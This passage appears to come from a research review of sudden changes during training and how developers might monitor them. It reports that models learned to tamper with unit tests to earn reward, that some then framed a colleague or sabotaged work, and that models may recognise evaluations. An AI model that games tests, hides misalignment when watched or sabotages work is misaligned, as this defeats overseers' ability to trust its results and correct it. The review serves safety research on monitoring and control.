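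Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds. For about the first 10 steps, they tampered with the tests in many of their answers, but too clumsily to pass. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. Then they started tampering again, this time using a method that worked, and it soon dominated training. By the end, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests in 99.9 per cent of its answers and Llama in 78.9 per cent.

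The tipping point depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to tampering, though Llama still did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to tampering.

The training method helps to explain why a successful exploit spreads so quickly. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the algorithm reinforces an answer according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Take the simplest case, with only two kinds of answer and very large groups, and let p be the share of answers that use a successful exploit. If the exploit earns more than the alternative, p grows at a rate proportional to

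[p(1 − p)]^1.5.

At p = 1 per cent, this is about 127 times slower than at p = 50 per cent. An exploit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then become the dominant behaviour, even if the model's concepts do not change.

Wu and Tang's measurements suggest that reinforcement learning did not change how the model internally represented the concepts they studied. For each of three concepts (taking an illegitimate shortcut, deception and awareness of being evaluated), they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed the concept, and used the average difference in activations as its direction. None of the sentences was about programming. For all three concepts, the directions before and after reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, whether or not the model had learned to hack.

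Meanwhile, the average projection of the model's activations onto the shortcut direction rose closely in step with the rate of hacking. It stayed flat in models that could not alter the tests. In 97 per cent of comparisons, an answer that exploited the tests had a higher shortcut score than one that did not. Unrelated directions, such as one for wordiness, distinguished these answers little better than chance. The scores for deception and awareness of evaluation followed hacking much less closely.

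We would expect this pattern from recruitment. But Wu and Tang compared the directions only before and after training, so they could have missed a temporary change in between. The stability of three directions is also little evidence about whether the rest of the representation changed. The shortcut score rose together with hacking, so it identified hacking well but gave no clear advance warning.

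The score was still useful during training. When Wu and Tang reduced the reward for answers with high shortcut scores, the final hacking rate fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 15.1 per cent in Llama.

The timing of reward hacking varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model with an AI judge and gave extra reward for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They recorded the score with and without this bonus to see when the model began to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, the behaviour then surged within 100 steps.

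The starting point sometimes depended on the threshold used to define it. Across 12 thresholds, the estimates fell within 4 steps of each other in one experiment but were spread over 142 steps in another. The model usually began to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. This early sign is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but finding it required no access to the model's internals.

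### Whether broad misalignment follows

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack coding tasks then behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. This makes reward hacking more worrying, because its effects may not be limited to the tasks being hacked.

In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two main set-ups. In one, they described the exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits. Reward hacking was common in both set-ups, although two of the models did not learn it from the documents. Broad misalignment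 was much less consistent.

A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was among the most misaligned. After it trained on the documents and learned to hack, it was tested on whether it would frame a colleague, and it failed 65 per cent of the time with one random seed and 39 per cent with another. On Betley's questions, the two runs gave misaligned answers 2.5 and 3.5 per cent of the time. The first run's overall score of 12.8 per cent is an average over six tests, and the colleague test accounts for nearly 11 of those percentage points.

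These results give little evidence about when misalignment appeared. Golechha and colleagues tested one run at successive checkpoints, but tested each of the others at a single checkpoint, chosen just after hacking had peaked. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so hacking cannot have caused all of the misalignment.

When the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, one Olmo model still exploited the tests, but the reasoning it wrote before answering more often described an honest attempt. It also showed less broad misalignment.

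In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found hacking with essentially no broad misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable scoring, without documents or hints. Both models learned to hack, sometimes on new kinds of task. But their answers to Betley's questions did not change, and their misalignment scores were close to zero on the tests from Anthropic's study, except for one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training. Both models did become misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on written examples, so they are not immune.

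Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general trait. They also suggest that documents about reward hacking, which the two earlier studies used, may teach a model to associate hacking with a malicious character.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on documents can create this kind of association. The researchers trained two models on documents about an invented character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models did neither. The researchers then fine-tuned them only to explain science in the rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Models that had not seen the documents did not do this after the same fine-tuning. Across three invented characters, the character's other behaviour appeared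 in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, up from zero before fine-tuning.

In these experiments, the important internal change came first and had no visible effect on its own. Someone testing the model's behaviour right after it was trained on the documents would have missed this change, unless they happened to prompt the model to act out the first behaviour, which also brought out the second.

However, documents cannot fully explain the different results. In the UK experiments, some models that learned about the exploits only from the prompt also became somewhat misaligned. For instance, the 32-billion-weight Olmo model framed a colleague in 27 per cent of tests.

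### Jumps with an internal counterpart

Reward hacking in Wu and Tang's two small models has the clearest internal counterpart of these sudden changes in behaviour. Wu and Tang tracked behaviour and activations through the same runs and found that the models came to rely more on a shortcut direction that existed before training.

Different experiments have studied when emergent misalignment appears and what happens inside the model. Schreiber and Goldstein measured when the change happened but did not look inside the models, so we don't know what internal change, if any, accompanied the sharp drop in DeepSeek-V3.1. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that misaligned models use existing personas, as did Nadaf, but neither study showed that this happens suddenly when misalignment appears. The UK team and Yudelson and Ivanov measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the models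 that became misaligned had used a persona and the others had not.

None of these studies found a sudden reorganisation like the ones in small networks, though few of them looked for one. If fine-tuning usually works by recruiting an existing direction, the direction to monitor may exist before fine-tuning begins, which is an advantage over pretraining. But measures of how many directions a model uses, such as effective rank, could easily miss the change, because a model can move further along one existing direction while the overall shape of its representation stays almost the same.

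## What sudden change would mean for oversight of a training run

In a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that transitions are the points overseers most need to detect. Between transitions, a model changes slowly, so outside observers can extrapolate its behaviour and have time to respond, but at a transition that extrapolation fails. Lavie and colleagues add that if models acquire capabilities without any prior signal, they may move abruptly from one risk class to another, leaving no time to prepare.

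Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2, 3, 4 and then 5 per cent of the time in four successive tests, and its developer plans to have safeguards ready by the time it reaches 20 per cent. If that trend continues, the model will reach 20 per cent after about 15 more tests. But if the next result is 60 per cent, the model has already passed that threshold and the developer has no time left to prepare the safeguards.

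Whether a change counts as slow depends on how often developers test the model. A rise that takes 5,000 steps looks gradual if they test every 100 steps, but looks like a jump if they test every 10,000. Slow change is no safer than sudden change if nobody is measuring the behaviour that changes.

One reply to Wentworth is that many jumps follow gradual internal changes, as in modular addition and fact recall, so an observer who measures those changes can extrapolate again. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, made a similar point in the same discussion, calling training and test performance "lagging indicators" of a transition. Murfet thought the learning coefficient reveals an ongoing transition sooner than performance does, but did not know if this was soon enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

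Developers usually have to know the mechanism behind an ability to choose what to measure. General measures such as RankMe don't require this knowledge, but they have not distinguished runs that acquire an ability from runs that don't. A developer could find the mechanism in a small model and watch for it in a larger one. This should work for induction heads, which form in models of very different sizes, but it can't work for abilities that no earlier model has had, which are the ones overseers most need to be warned about. Fine-tuning may be easier to monitor, since the persona directions involved in emergent misalignment seem to exist before fine-tuning begins.

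### When testing the finished model is not enough

A sudden change during training does no harm until someone uses the model. If the developer tests the finished model thoroughly, it makes little difference whether a dangerous ability appeared suddenly or gradually. The developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint if they dislike the result. So watching the run itself is worthwhile only if the final tests could come too late or give wrong results.

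Reinforcement learning is one such situation, because the model may run code and use tools during training. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes how a misaligned model used this way could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

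Final tests can also mislead if the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A developer might then learn more from an earlier checkpoint that could not yet tell a test from real use, but only if someone had saved and tested one.

### What triggers a test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current in December. Its basic schedule follows the calendar: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report covers the models Anthropic has released, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models in internal use if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

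Anthropic must write an extra analysis between Risk Reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds than any model it has already analysed in public. In the second case, it must publish the analysis "within 30 days of determining" that the risks are greater.

The policy does not tie any test to a number of training steps or to particular checkpoints, and a transition halfway through pretraining does not trigger any requirement. For a model in internal use, the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be long after the model changed. These are minimum requirements, and Anthropic probably tests more often in practice. The Risk Report has sections on reviewing models before internal deployment and on monitoring during training.

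The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy came closer to setting a schedule for assessments during training. It required a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements) or after six months of improvements following pretraining. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic said had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

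The original policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer. If a test shows that reaching a dangerous capability would take at least six times the current effective compute, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, the capability should still be at least a further 1.5-fold increase away. This works only if developers can predict how capability will grow. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale".

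That was in October 2024. The August 2026 Risk Report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Both statements are about moving from one model to a larger one, so neither shows what happens within a single training run.

Other developers' first frameworks also used effective compute. OpenAI's, from December 2023, planned tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers who sign it choose their own trigger points for lighter evaluations during development, for example by time, training compute or development stage, and sets no fixed interval for testing.

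### How often to look

Suppose an internal warning appears 975 steps before an ability does, the median lead in Howe's experiments on induction heads, and a developer tests a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. If the ability is equally likely to arrive at any point between two tests, the chance that a test falls between the warning and the ability is 975/2,000, or about 49 per cent. In the remaining cases, the last test before the ability arrives comes too early to show the warning.

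Testing more often raises this chance and then lengthens the notice:

| Steps between tests | Chance of catching the warning | Average notice when caught | Shortest notice when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 488 steps | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 488 steps | Almost none |
| 500 | 100% | 725 steps | 475 steps |
| 100 | 100% | 925 steps | 875 steps |

Halving the interval between tests from 2,000 to 1,000 steps nearly doubles the chance of a warning but does not increase the average notice a warning gives. To guarantee at least 475 steps of notice, the developer has to test every 500 steps. Planning around the shortest lead would be wiser than planning around the median. Howe's shortest lead was 825 steps, which would reduce the guaranteed notice from testing every 500 steps to 325.

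All of this assumes that the test includes the internal measurement. A purely behavioural test in the same window would detect almost nothing, because the ability has hardly begun to appear.

Full safety evaluations are too slow to run every 100 steps. If one takes as much computation as 200 training steps, running it every 2,000 steps adds 10 per cent to the run's computation, and running it every 500 adds 40 per cent. An internal monitor, such as Howe's previous-token score, needs only a small batch of text. If it takes half as much computation as a training step, running it every 100 steps adds 0.5 per cent. The developer can then save the full evaluation for checkpoints the monitor flags.

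The length of the notice is much harder to estimate in hours or days. If each step of a large run takes 20 seconds, 975 steps pass in about five and a half hours, which is too short for most serious evaluations. But Howe found that the lead was more stable as a proportion, with the alarm typically coming 84 per cent of the way from the start of training to the event. For an ability that appears on day 60 of a run, the alarm would come on about day 50, giving nearly ten days' notice. Nobody knows which estimate is more accurate for a large model, or whether either applies to abilities other than copying.

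If the lead is proportional, schedules based on compute look very sparse. Within a single run, effective compute grows roughly in line with the number of steps, so under a fourfold rule the next test after step 25,000 comes at step 100,000. When tests come at every k-fold increase, the chance that one falls between the alarm and the event is about

ln(1/0.84) / ln k,

provided that the event is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale. This gives roughly 25 per cent for tests at every doubling, 13 per cent for every fourfold increase and 10 per cent for every sixfold increase. To be certain of catching the alarm, a developer would have to test each time the run had grown by about 19 per cent. These intervals were meant for tracking capability from one generation of models to the next, so it is no surprise that they suit this purpose badly.

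### Pausing, and the price of false alarms

Even short notice is enough if the developer pauses training when the monitor raises an alarm, because the ability cannot appear while the developer evaluates the current checkpoint. Pausing should also be safer than changing the training settings during a transition, which produced the worst models in Chen and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

A monitor that runs 1,000 times during training and misfires at random in 1 per cent of checks would produce ten false alarms on average. If every alarm causes a three-day pause, these would add a month to a 90-day run. Requiring two alarms in a row before pausing would reduce false pauses to about 0.1 per run if the errors are independent, but it would delay the response to a real change by one check interval.

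Errors in neural networks may well not be independent, though. In Howe's trap language, the previous-token head had formed, so checking again would only have confirmed the alarm. A developer can reduce such false alarms only by adding a different kind of evidence, as Howe's combined rule does.

Watching for many abilities at once increases the risk of a false alarm. Howe's results could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent per run for a single precursor. With 20 independent precursors at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 85 per cent, and the average would be 1.8 per run. If each false alarm took three days, the average delay would be five or six days per run. A developer might accept that delay for a dangerous capability, but probably not for every circuit that interests researchers.

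A cheaper rule lets training continue but forbids anyone to use the new checkpoints until the evaluation is finished. If the result is bad, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved at the alarm and loses only the computation since then. This works well for pretraining, where the model only predicts text, but less well for reinforcement learning if the model has access to real systems while it trains.

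Any such rule depends on the developer's willingness to stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it remains free to pause at other times. Neither version provides for a pause because of an internal warning sign.

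Developers can also try to prevent emergent misalignment, which avoids having to predict when it will happen. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compares four ways of altering fine-tuning. Two keep the model close to a safe reference model, one in its outputs and the other in its internal features. A third adds an "evil persona" direction during training. The fourth, which worked best overall, mixes in ordinary instruction-following examples, chosen by how much their probability differs between an aligned and a misaligned model. This requires a misaligned model for comparison, so it helps most against a failure that somebody has already produced. It could complement early stopping, which requires a checkpoint from before the model became misaligned.

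### When safety rests on limited capability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause a catastrophe, because it is not inclined to, or because safeguards would stop it. Only the first argument fails automatically when the model becomes more capable, and Anthropic seems to have relied mainly on that argument for assurance about its models in the summer of 2026.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident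 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This is consistent with Anthropic's policy, which expects that an early case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations", and that developers will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. It is hard to know when that point has come. If capability grows smoothly, a developer can estimate from the trend how long the argument from limited capability will hold. After a sudden rise, that argument could already be wrong while the latest published assessment still described the risk as low. The developer would then have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, in which the reviewers had less confidence.

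The October review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so they could not independently check how the models' capabilities had developed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

A second review, from November, had much better access and shows how hard capability is to track. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Nearly four months after that date, the company and its outside reviewers could still reasonably differ about whether the models had crossed it. Nothing suggests that a sudden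 jump caused the uncertainty, but a jump would leave even less time to settle such a question.

### Internal detectors on frontier runs

No developer appears to have reported using a detector of internal transitions while training a frontier model. The closest thing in Anthropic's policy is a plan for systematic alignment assessments that include mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The company also plans to log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with its published principles for its models. Such a search could find unsuitable data or processes, but it would not show that the model's representations had reorganised.

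The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody uses such detectors, because developers keep much about their training secret. Under its policy, Anthropic may remove details such as training methods from its public Risk Reports. A developer could test a detector without risking a current run by applying it to saved checkpoints from earlier runs and counting how many alarms preceded a real change.
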